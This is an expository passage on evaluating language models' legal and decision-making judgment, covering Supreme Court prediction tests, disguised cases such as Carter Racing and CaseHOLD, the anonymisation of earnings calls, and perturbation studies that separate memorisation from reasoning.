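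Its probabilities are somewhat better evidence of skill. The Brier score for cases was 0.16, while a forecaster who gave every case a 73% chance of reversal would have scored 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20. Stiglitz's own benchmark, a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time, is much easier to beat.

The errors also suggest that the model predicted "reverse" by default when it had little other basis for a prediction. According to Stiglitz, it missed five of the six cases in which the Court unanimously affirmed. (The paper's breakdown by vote margin allows for only three errors across all the 9–0 cases, so one of these counts seems to be wrong.) If the justices agree because the law is clear, these cases should have been among the easiest for a model that understood the law.

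### A prediction published before the ruling

A tester who publishes a prediction before the court rules doesn't have to rely on a model's stated training cutoff. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) did this on June 17, 2026 for Chatrie v. United States. Police investigating a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. The data led them to Okello Chatrie, who argued that the warrant was unconstitutional. Fourteen of the fifteen appeals court judges voted to let the evidence stand, though they split evenly on whether the police had carried out a "search" under the Constitution.

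The testers gave three commercial legal tools (CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé) the briefs, the hearing transcript and part of the case record. All three predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2.

On June 29, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that obtaining the data was a search, because people can reasonably expect their phone's location to be private. The vote was 6–3 (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*). The tools correctly predicted which side the Court would take on that question, but each was wrong about at least one justice.

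The test is clean but very small. "Reverse" is the best guess for any case the Court takes, and three tools reading the same documents under the same prompt are not three independent tests. The testers do not claim to have measured accuracy. They ran each tool once and could not rule out that a tool had used outside material, which by then could have included commentary on the hearing.

The prompt also limits what the tools' reasoning can show. It had each tool set out the governing law, predict each justice's vote, and then write a majority opinion applying that law to the case. The opinion therefore justified a result the tool had already predicted.

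### Giving Claude the briefs

In June 2024, Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases before the Supreme Court, gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in all 37 cases the Court had decided after full argument so far that term. He asked Claude to decide the cases rather than predict the Court's rulings. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes the results. Claude reached the Court's result in 27 cases, and in the other 10 Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He concluded that Claude could already do a justice's job.

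All 37 rulings came after the training cutoff for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic gives as August 2023, because the term began that October. The briefs were also written before the rulings, so this informal experiment avoids leaks from both the training data and the briefs better than many academic papers have.

Claude's score of 27 out of 37, or 73%, is weak evidence of its judgment. Always answering "reverse" would have scored the same in the following term, and with so few cases Claude's true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 85%. Some of its apparent disagreements with the Court also aren't real. In DeVillier v. Texas, for example, the Court sent the case back without deciding the question Claude had answered. Unikowsky's preference for Claude's analysis is more interesting, but it is one reader's opinion, and he knew which analysis was Claude's.

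Unikowsky's second experiment, in July 2025, is more open to contamination from the training data. According to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from Williams v. Reed, a case Unikowsky had argued, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked at the hearing. Many of the answers sounded plausible, and Unikowsky judged that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. But the Court decided the case in February 2025, and Anthropic gives March 2025 as the model's cutoff, so the training data may have included the ruling. It may also have included the transcript of the October 2024 hearing, with Unikowsky's own answers.

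Ho and Martin repeated the exercise with newer models and an appeals-court case about TikTok. On one question, the model's first answer contained arguments that the government's lawyer had made only after a judge pressed for them. The courts had resolved that dispute by January 2025, after much public argument, so the model may have learned those points from people who had more time to think than the lawyer.

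A different question in the TikTok exercise misstated the ruling in an earlier Supreme Court case. The model accepted the false premise and reasoned from it. A lawyer should have caught the error, but a test that only compares the model's results with the court's might never reveal that the model missed it.

### What agreement with a court shows

Suppose that every case has a right answer, that there are only two possible results, and that the Court gets 80% of cases right. A model that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors have nothing to do with the Court's, will agree with the Court when both are right or both are wrong:

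0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the Court decided 20% of cases wrongly, a model that was always right would agree with it 80% of the time. Claude 3 Opus agreed with the Court about that often, but so did the rule of always answering "reverse". The same score could therefore come from a better judge than the Court or from a rule that ignores the case. Stiglitz's model, which only predicts votes, scored slightly higher. Nobody knows the Court's real error rate, and many lawyers would deny that it has one, but if the Court makes any mistakes, a model that copies them will agree with it more often than a model that is always right.

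Copying doesn't require much law. Stiglitz recounts a contest over the Supreme Court's 2002 term between a statistical program and 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The program knew six things about each case:

- which appeals court it came from
- the area of law
- what kind of party was appealing
- what kind of party was on the other side
- whether the lower court's decision leaned liberal or conservative
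- whether the appeal claimed that something was unconstitutional

It predicted 75% of cases correctly, and the experts, who knew the law, averaged 59%.

Stiglitz's model has far more information, but some of its skill is of the same kind. Stiglitz compared it with a version that had no information about the hearings. Including the hearings improved predictions for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor by more than ten percentage points, but hardly improved those for Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The model partly works by inferring from a justice's questions which side that justice favours. Any experienced lawyer does this too, but this inference gives no reason for ruling either way.

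The legal realists, who explain law by what judges actually do, would say that prediction is a good measure. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that by the law he meant only "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact." A client deciding whether to settle wants that kind of prediction, and elegantly argued advice is bad if it is regularly wrong about the courts. Realists can also point out that a ruling by the highest court becomes the law for everyone else, whatever the quality of its reasons.

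Formalists, who hold that legal rules applied to the facts settle what the result should be, can reply that courts can err, so agreeing with a court is evidence of good judgment only to the extent that the court is reliable. Thompson v. United States gives them some evidence that the rules matter. The defendant had been convicted of making false statements to a federal agency. Stiglitz's model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they usually side against criminal defendants. Both justices joined the Court in voting to reverse, because the statute forbids false statements and doesn't mention misleading ones. A prediction based on a close reading of the statute might have been more accurate than one based on how the justices usually vote.

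Both views describe part of what courts do, and how much each applies depends on the court. A lower court bound by clear precedent has little freedom, so a model that agrees with thousands of its rulings, working from case files that don't reveal them, probably knows the law. The Supreme Court mostly hears cases in which good arguments conflict, and to some extent it makes the law as it decides them, so agreement with its rulings depends more on knowing the justices.

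Realism is much less useful to the person who has to decide. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that people inside a legal system use its rules to guide their conduct and do not merely predict what officials will do. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reports that at a hearing in March 2026 Justice Alito asked Unikowsky whether the Court should ask Claude to decide the case. If Claude worked like Stiglitz's model, it could only estimate how Alito would vote.

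A tester has to say which task the model was given. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) distinguish predicting court decisions from exercising legal judgment. They point out that tasks such as drafting a legal argument have no single correct answer to check against. A prompt that asks a model to act as the justices blurs prediction and judgment, because the model can follow it either by imitating the nine justices or by weighing the arguments.

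The Chatrie case shows how much a model's score can depend on which court's ruling is used as the answer key. Before the full appeals court took up the case, a panel of its judges held that the police had not carried out a search. The Supreme Court later held that they had. A model that read the file and answered "search" would have been wrong under the panel's ruling and right under the Supreme Court's.

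The cases in which a model and a court disagree are therefore more informative than the overall score. A tester could choose such cases from after the model's training cutoff, put both opinions into the same format, and ask several lawyers which is better argued without telling them which is the model's. The lawyers should include some who favour each side, since people tend to admire arguments for conclusions they already hold, and none should know how the case was decided. The tester could also examine what influenced the model by separately changing the relevant law and how sympathetic the parties are, as one experiment did with a war-crimes appeal.

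## Hiding which case it is

Tests on new rulings and events leave out the decisions that people have argued about longest. A tester can still use an older case by replacing the details that identify it and keeping the facts the decision depended on. A model that doesn't recognise the case should then have to reason from those facts. Business schools were disguising cases this way for their students long before language models existed.

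### The shuttle launch as a motor race

Carter Racing is a teaching case about a racing team that must decide whether to run on a cold morning. It is modelled on the Challenger launch, which the text never mentions. *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021) is a later version. The team's engine has failed in 7 of 24 races, each time because a gasket blew. One mechanic suspects the cold but can't prove it. The chief mechanic has charted the failures against temperature and sees no pattern. It is 40°F outside, the team has never raced below 53°F, and the owners have an hour to decide. A good finish could bring a sponsorship worth $1 million a year, while another blown engine on national television would lose the team that sponsorship and a $500,000 oil contract.

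The evidence is almost the same as Thiokol's. The 7 failures in 24 and the 53°F minimum are the shuttle's figures, and the chart again leaves out the runs without damage. In the second part of the case, Brittain and Sitkin even include an owner who objects that the engine also failed at 75°F, just as somebody on the call raised an objection about the soot.

The disguise works well on people. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave a modified version to graduate business students in Paris. It included a second chart, of the races without failures, which gave the students enough information to see that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of the 108 students with no prior training against biased reasoning, 72.2% chose to race, as did 58.8% of the 182 who had first played a game that teaches people to look for evidence against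 their own view. Far fewer would have chosen to race if many of them had recognised the shuttle.

Sellier and colleagues took two precautions that matter even more with a language model. They renamed the Carter Racing case so that students couldn't find the solution online, and they excluded 26 students who weren't certain that the case was new to them. A model may well have read Carter Racing, along with notes that give away the answer, so this already disguised case needs to be disguised again.

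The motor race also changes the normative question. NASA was risking a crew, whereas the team's owners are weighing money, though the chief mechanic remarks that drivers risk their lives. The racing story has no rule about who bears the burden of proof. A model that withdraws from the race may have noticed that the chart leaves out the successful races, but it hasn't shown that it knows who should have carried that burden in 1986. Lopez-Lira and colleagues distinguish disguises that preserve the original question from those that can only demonstrate a capability on a different one, and Carter Racing is the second kind.

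### The procedure

With a language model, the test goes roughly as follows:

1. Give the model the original case and record its answer.
2. Replace the names, dates, places and citations, using the same replacement each time a name recurs. Keep the structure and the facts that bear on the decision.
3. Check that the rewriting hasn't damaged the case.
4. Ask a model to name the real case. If it can, disguise the text further and ask again.
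5. Give the model the disguised case in a fresh conversation and compare the answers.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, automated the rewriting and the recognition check for earnings call transcripts, following a procedure from earlier finance research. One language model masks the identifying details, and a second model tries to name the company and the date. If the second model gets close to either, the first paraphrases the text and the second tries again. They allow three rounds, each with more aggressive masking, and keep the last version even if it still fails the check.

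### Matching citations to holdings

American judges often follow a citation with a few words in parentheses about what the cited court decided, which lawyers call the holding. Each question in the CaseHOLD dataset removes those words and offers five holdings to choose from. One is the original, and the others come from citations with similar wording. The 5,314 test questions come from public court opinions, which models have probably read.

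Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each passage with fictitious case names and citations. For example, "In re Allstate" became "In re Nationwide", with new volume and page numbers. The typical rewrite changed about 10% of the text. On the rewritten passages, GPT-4o gave the same answer as before to 88% of the questions, and its macro-F1 score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728.

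Twelve percent of the answers changed, but the score hardly moved. Changes for the better must have nearly cancelled changes for the worse, which looks more like noise than a loss of the model's memory of the cases. Arvin notes that even an extra space in a prompt can change a model's answers. Rewriting some passages with the real names left in would have shown how much of the change was noise.

The text was also only lightly disguised. In the example Arvin prints, the rewritten passage keeps a long quotation from the original opinion and the section numbers of the federal statutes, so a model that had memorized the original could still have recognised it.

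### Four versions of the same passage

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and nine newer models, and added two conditions. In one, the model is given the real passage without the citation whose holding it must identify. In the other, it is given only that citation. Four of the models are "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 20%.

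| Model | Original | Citation removed | Fictitious names and citations | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | | |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| d1-ultra | 86.2 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 63.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 45.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 73.8 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 41.7 |
| *Models that write text* | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 74.4 |
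| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 50.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 77.6 | 74.4 | 72.7 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 73.4 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 34.7 |

The citation-only score measures how much a model has learned about the cited cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.4%, so it has learned a great deal of this case law. The two middle columns show whether it needs that knowledge. A model that relied entirely on recognising the cited case would fall to about 20% without the citation. Gemini fell only from 88.7% to 83.5%, so the rest of the passage was nearly always enough.

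Demir concludes that the models have learned much of the case law but do not depend on it. That is fair if "depend on" means "need", but a model may still use what it has learned when the citation is there, and it would score well either way.

If memory explained the losses, the models with the highest citation-only scores should lose the most points. Across the ten models, the correlation between that score and the points lost is −0.28 for fictitious names and 0.58 for the removed citation. Neither figure is firm with so few models, but the two suggest that the loss from fictitious names comes mainly from the rewriting, while removing the citation may have deprived the higher-scoring models of some useful knowledge. The losses are small in any case, since two percentage points is eight questions.

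The sample may make the disguise look slightly better than it is. Demir started with 500 passages and checked the rewrites automatically, dropping 76 that had changed too much and 18 in which the citation could not be located. Passages full of case names are presumably the most likely to change too much, and they are also where recognition would help most. The remaining 406 were slightly easier than the full test, since every model did better on them.

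Another of Demir's experiments shows that a model can answer without relying on memory and still read carelessly. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and let the model answer "none of these". Gemini still picked a holding in 37.8% of them, and GPT-4o-mini in 85.6%. A high score on the ordinary test may depend a lot on choosing whichever holding sounds closest.

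### Companies that GPT-4o could still name

In finance, masking identifying details has often failed to hide identities. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, places, dates and numbers in the opening statements of earnings calls from 2006 to 2023, then asked GPT-4o which company was speaking and when. One statement mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division, design centres and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

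The model identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. For other companies, it was right 65.8% of the time for the largest third, 40.8% for the middle third and 30.9% for the smallest. It had more trouble with dates, giving the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls but only 8.1% of those from the largest third of companies.

Shorter texts revealed less about which company they described. Given at least ten masked headlines about one company from a single month, GPT-4o correctly named the company 55.6% of the time for the largest tenth of companies. Given one headline, it was correct 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare that with 1.4% for a random guess, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been correct 7.0% of the time, so a single masked headline revealed very little.

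A model can also name a company without recalling what happened to it. GPT-4o named the company in 28.6% of the monthly groups of headlines from after its training cutoff and 21.1% of those from before. The later news was not in its training data, so it must have used general information about what each company does. However, a model that recognises the Challenger launch has almost certainly learned the outcome too.

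Replacing more words doesn't necessarily hide more. Wu and colleagues used an ordinary name-finding program to replace 18.9% of the text, and GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.9% of the companies. When they masked and paraphrased the text with a language model instead, it left placeholders in only 11.5% of the text, and GPT-4o-mini could name only 9.0% of the companies. That is much better than Lopez-Lira and colleagues' result with the same general approach, but the comparison favors Wu and colleagues, who used a smaller model to guess the names and had already reworked any text that failed a similar check.

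A single identifying detail left in the text can determine which case a model guesses. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) tried exchanging names between transcripts instead of inventing new ones. One exchange put IC Validator, a product of the chip-design company Synopsys, into a passage from its competitor Cadence. Two language models attributed the passage to Synopsys, perhaps because of that name. Similarly, a model would probably guess Challenger if the word "O-ring" were left in.

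### What else a disguise removes

A drop in the score after disguise may be partly due to lost evidence rather than lost memory, because names and numbers can help in judging a case. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs, which is a sign of deeper trouble at a failing retailer but may be sensible cost control at a profitable technology company. After disguise, both announcements read "FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and nobody can tell them apart.

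To measure how much information is lost by disguising the text, they used 2,488 earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. The model estimated how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade each company's credit within a year. When the model read the original text, an increase of one standard deviation in its estimate went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. The figure was 4.7 points when a program had replaced the names and numbers, and 4.9 when a language model had rewritten the text. More of the lost information came from numbers and the names of companies and people than from places. Original news headlines also predicted share returns better than disguised ones.

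Wu and colleagues then checked what the model cited as evidence for each risk. They estimate that about two-fifths of the loss came from the disguised text leading the model to cite different evidence or none. The rest came from the model citing the same passage but judging it differently. This second effect is worrying for a test of judgment, because a disguise can change how a model weighs a fact that is still in the text.

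A disguise can also help a model. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports that removing company names improved the trading results of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on headlines from its training period. The explanation offered there is distraction, meaning that the model's general opinion of a company interferes with its reading of the news. The change in a score therefore mixes three effects:

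drop = help from memory + help from lost information − harm from distraction

A drop of zero could mean that memory did nothing, or that the three effects cancelled. To separate them, a tester can disguise cases from after the training cutoff in the same way. Memory of the outcome can't help with those, so

help from memory ≈ (drop on old cases) − (drop on new cases)

If disguising the cases lowers a model's score by 12 points on old cases and 5 on new ones, about 7 points of its undisguised score on the old cases came from memory. This assumes that the names were equally informative and equally distracting in both sets, which is easier to defend for routine tribunal claims than for famous decisions.

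Wu and colleagues made a related comparison and found no sign that memory had helped, even with the original transcripts. But their older transcripts came from the last year before the cutoff, and a model may recall very little from that year, as Gao and colleagues found with Llama.

### When a disguise is likely to hold

The legal and financial results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The two CaseHOLD studies measured whether scores fell, not whether models could name the disguised cases. Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured whether GPT-4o could name the company. A model might recognise a CaseHOLD passage despite its fictitious names and still gain nothing, because the surrounding argument already shows which holding fits. Recognising a company could help a model more, because it may then know how the company's next year went, which a real forecaster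 could not know.

Fame and length make a case harder to hide. The gap between large and small companies shows the effect of fame, and the headlines show the effect of length. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes research that found little risk of language models re-identifying people in well-anonymised Swiss court decisions, though the researchers warned that the risk could grow. Most people in court cases are obscure, which makes them harder to identify.

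Famous decisions are bad candidates for disguise because people have written about them for decades, their files are long, and knowing the outcome can influence any judgment of them. The details that identify a case are also often the ones that matter to the decision. For example, a tester who removes the joint temperatures from the Challenger file also removes the engineers' case against launching.

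Moving the story to another setting, as Carter Racing does, is therefore better than blanking out details, because it preserves the relations between the facts. The tester should also change the figures, since a model could identify the launch from 7 failures in 24 attempts and a coldest run at 53°F. Nine failures in 31 runs, with temperatures in Celsius, could support the same inference about temperature and failure. Each change makes the story less like the original decision, so someone who knows the case should confirm that the right answer and the reasons for it are still the same.

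### Asking the model to name the case

Any test that uses disguised cases should include a recognition check. In its simplest form, the tester gives the model the disguised text and asks which real case or event it describes. Some precautions make the answer more useful:

- Ask in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't prompt the model to look for a hidden case while it is judging.
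- Ask for several guesses, several times, and also ask what happened next.
- Count a retelling as recognition. "This is Carter Racing" gives away as much as "this is Challenger".
- Include some invented cases. If the model says "Challenger" whenever an engineer objects to something, the name tells the tester little.

The model that tries to name the case should be at least as capable as any model under test. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), nine models had to say which of two forms a Dutch court document took, and the text often contained the answer. When Ovcharov masked the telltale words, a simple keyword search fell from 96.5% to 51.2%, no better than guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33 points and another model lost 48, but Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1. Sonnet may have worked out the answer legitimately from the rest of the document, but a tester who had tried the mask only on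 the weaker models would have thought the mask hid far more than it did.

If the model names the case, the disguise has failed, and its verdict is no better as evidence than a verdict on the undisguised case. If it doesn't name the case, the disguise may still have failed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a recognition test checks only some of the ways to retrieve what a model has stored, so keeping only the cases it can't name doesn't solve the problem. A model might fail to identify a company and still remember that firms in that industry did badly that year. It might also recognise the case and not say so.

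A model's memory of similar cases can help it even when it can't identify the particular one. Suppose a racing team's technician senses a danger but can't prove it, a manager shows an incomplete chart, and a sponsor is waiting. Anyone who has read a few business-school cases will expect the technician to be right. A model could advise the team to withdraw for that reason alone, without having heard of Carter Racing or noticing that the chart leaves out 17 races.

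## Changing the facts so that the right answer changes

If a model tells the racing team to withdraw because worried technicians in business-school cases tend to be right, it will give the same advice when the technician is wrong. A tester can reveal this by deliberately changing facts in the case, edits that researchers call perturbations. A good test includes both edits that should reverse the verdict and edits that should make no difference. The tester gives the model the original and each edited version in separate conversations and compares the answers.

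For the Challenger launch, the decisive edit might raise the joint temperature to 75°F, and the irrelevant one might put a different satellite in the cargo bay. The tester doesn't have to hide which case it is. The decisive edit is more informative when the case is famous, because a model trained on thousands of statements that the launch was a mistake must contradict them to answer "launch".

### Four possible results

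| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive fact edited | Correct | Error: missed change |
| Irrelevant fact edited | Error: false alarm | Correct |

When a model misses a change that should alter its verdict, this suggests that it is repeating the real verdict from memory, regardless of what the file now contains. A false alarm, in which the model changes its verdict over a detail that shouldn't affect it, suggests distraction, though both errors can have other causes.

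Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts establish the charge in one version but not in the other, where a single condition has been changed. Models tended to return a guilty verdict even after the change, which Wang and colleagues call guilty bias. The original cases are public, so the models may have remembered some of the convictions, but a model that convicts nearly everybody would make the same error on cases it had never seen. As with disguised cases, making the same kinds of edits to cases from after the training cutoff can distinguish the two explanations.

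Recall can also cause false alarms. If a new name stops the model from recognising the case, the model may work out the verdict instead of recalling it, and reach a different one.

Changes in a model's answer can also be noise. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) collected 129,156 verdicts from four models on everyday moral dilemmas. Changes of verdict were concentrated in the ambiguous dilemmas, and how consistently a model answered the same dilemma predicted how often edits changed its verdict (correlations of 0.37 to 0.71). If a model answers "launch" in 70% of runs on an unedited file, two runs on that file will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A tester therefore has to run every version many times and compare the proportions.

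Scoring only one kind of edit can give bad models good scores. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model giving the same generic answer to every dilemma would look perfectly stable. The opposite mistake is to count only missed changes. Wang and colleagues report two error rates, one for guilty verdicts when the facts don't establish the charge and one for not-guilty verdicts when they do. If a model convicts in 90% of cases regardless of the facts, its error rates are 90% and 10%. If its developer makes it more lenient, and it now convicts in 60% of cases regardless of the facts, the rates become 60% and 40%. The model makes a third fewer wrongful convictions but is no better at telling the cases apart.

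This trade-off also appeared when Wang and colleagues altered the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They could reverse 71% to 83% of its wrongful convictions, depending on the type of case, but the same alterations weakened its correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases.

### The memorisation score

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, combined accuracy and consistency into one number. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the reader has to work out from their statements who does which. The score is

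memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

where the consistency ratio is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. When the change alters a character's statement, the solution changes too, so the model has to find a new answer.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change. Its score is

0.90 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.30

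This is the share of all the puzzles that the model solved only in their original form.

Xie and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on a known set of puzzles, so they knew which puzzles the models had seen. On training puzzles with eight characters, memorization scores reached about 0.5. When the researchers redefined knights as liars, the models got almost nothing right, and Llama 3 8B's memorization score was about 0.8. They suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. If so, part of that score reflects a general expectation rather than memory of particular puzzles. Both models also got better at new puzzles as they memorized the old ones, so a high score doesn't show that a model can't reason.

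A low score can also mislead, because a model that solves nothing scores zero. Xie and colleagues say a low score indicates reasoning only if accuracy is high.

The score works less well for verdicts, which often have only two possible values. A model that guesses at random gets half the original cases and half the edited ones right, so it scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 without having memorized anything. If every original case ends in a conviction and every edited case should end in an acquittal, a model that always predicts a conviction gets the maximum score of 1. A high score on verdicts is evidence of memory only if the model scores lower on new cases edited in the same way.

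### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on an entire appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). The judges had about 50 minutes to read the briefs and decide.

The defendant is a general who supplied ammunition, fuel and officers to an army in the Bosnian war, knowing that it was committing atrocities against civilians. A trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. His appeal depends on whether aiding and abetting requires help that is "specifically directed" at a crime. Both sides agree that he must go free if it does, because he aided the army as a whole.

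Spamann and Klöhn varied two things, which produced four versions. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, they were:

- **The precedent.** Some judges received the Šainović decision, which held that the law does not require specific direction. The others received Vasiljević, which used the phrase "specifically directed" while distinguishing aiding and abetting from another kind of liability.
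- **The defendant.** In some versions he is Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later led the United Serbia Party. In the others he is Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped to run a reconciliation commission and whose brief expresses deep regret for the bloodshed.

A judge who followed only precedent would uphold both men's convictions under Šainović and overturn both under Vasiljević. A judge who followed only sympathy would uphold Vuković's conviction and overturn Horvat's under either precedent.

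*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the same appeal. GPT-4o behaved like the students:

| | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

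Tech.co, a technology news site, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students did so in 85%. These figures are best treated as rough, because Tech.co also reports that sympathy swayed the judges "65% of the time", which is hard to match to the original study.

In that study, judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. But only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions, so the difference amounts to roughly seven judges. Comparing 15 judges with 16 gives a 95% margin of error of up to 35 points either way, so precedent could have had a considerable effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

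Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o judge more like the humans. In a summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they say they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the pattern held in further experiments.

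The researchers call GPT-4o a formalist and consider this a weakness. They argue that experienced judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, and that a model that decides like a student is a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges. They are treating the professionals' decisions as the correct answers, which is questionable when a defendant's later career and nationality swayed those decisions. Some judges would also reject this description of how they decide cases. In *Cyber-U*, a 2025 discussion of the study, federal bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that if the law compels her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it."

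The human pattern may not be general either. Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. GPT-4o may have failed to reproduce a pattern that judges show only in certain cases.

The experiment also can't show what the judges were responding to, because changing the defendant changed several facts at once. Vuković's allies shelled Sarajevo, and Horvat's shelled Mostar. Horvat learned of the atrocities partly through NATO, with which his army was cooperating. A judge who was harder on Vuković may have disliked his politics or may have read more about Sarajevo. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to add the regret, the later career and the nationality one at a time, which is impractical with 31 judges but easy with a model.

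### Had GPT-4o read the experiment?

The 2016 study came out years before GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, also came out years before the cutoff. It gave 299 judges in seven countries an international criminal appeal and again varied precedent and sympathy. GPT-4o's training data may well include the design and the results.

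It is hard to explain GPT-4o's answers as memory of the results, though. If it had copied the federal judges, it would have ignored precedent and gone easier on Horvat, but it did the opposite, even when asked to predict a panel's ruling. It is also unlikely to have copied the students, because the comparison with them came out after its training cutoff, unless it had seen an earlier draft.

GPT-4o is more likely to have been influenced by common opinion about judging. Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who expected precedent to matter more than the defendant's characteristics, and GPT-4o's decisions fit that expectation. A model could learn from this study, or from almost any introduction to law, that a good judge ignores sympathy. If GPT-4o recognised the sympathetic details as a test of bias, it may also have taken more care to ignore them than it would in an ordinary case.

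GPT-4o could also have recalled the real case. The appeal closely follows that of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general. A trial court sentenced him to 27 years, and an appeals court acquitted him in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction. If GPT-4o had relied on that acquittal, it would have overturned the conviction in all four versions. If it had relied on the real Šainović ruling, which rejected the requirement a year later, it would have upheld all four. Its answers changed with the precedent in the file, which is good evidence that it used the file, and much stronger evidence than a correct verdict on the unedited Perišić appeal would have been.

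### Deciding what the new answer should be

A program can calculate the new answer to an edited logic puzzle, but an edited legal case has no ruling to look up, so somebody has to decide what the ruling would be. Wang and colleagues planned the deciding condition for each case, then generated the altered version, ran automatic checks on the facts and the law, and had criminal-law annotators inspect a sample. If 5% of the new answers were still wrong, a perfect model would appear to get 5% of the edited cases wrong.

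A one-word error can make the answer key wrong. In the war-crimes experiment, Spamann and Klöhn mistakenly wrote in the prosecution's brief that Šainović "expressly required" specific direction, when they meant "rejected". The next sentence of the brief quoted the actual holding, and nothing in the judges' written reasons suggested that the error had misled anyone.

Warming the joints to 75°F in the Challenger case does not clearly change the right answer, because one earlier flight had suffered O-ring damage at that temperature and someone could reasonably refuse to fly with such a joint in any weather. If a model still answers "do not launch", its answer may reflect more careful reasoning than the tester's. Removing the damage from the flight record as well would make the right answer clear, but it would also make the case easier and change two facts at once.

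People can often agree on how a change in the facts should affect the answer more easily than on the answer itself. Engineers may disagree about whether 50°F is warm enough, but they would agree that warmer joints don't strengthen the case against launching. A tester could therefore run the file at 26°F, 40°F, 52°F, 54°F, 66°F and 75°F and check that the share of "launch" answers doesn't fall as the temperature rises. If the share jumps between 52°F and 54°F, the model is probably following Thiokol's proposed limit of 53°F and not the data, because rings had suffered damage on warmer flights too.

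These edits all change the evidence. To test the normative part of the judgment, the tester can keep the evidence the same and change the rule. One version would put the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, and another on the objectors. A model that understands the burden of proof should change its answer between the two versions.

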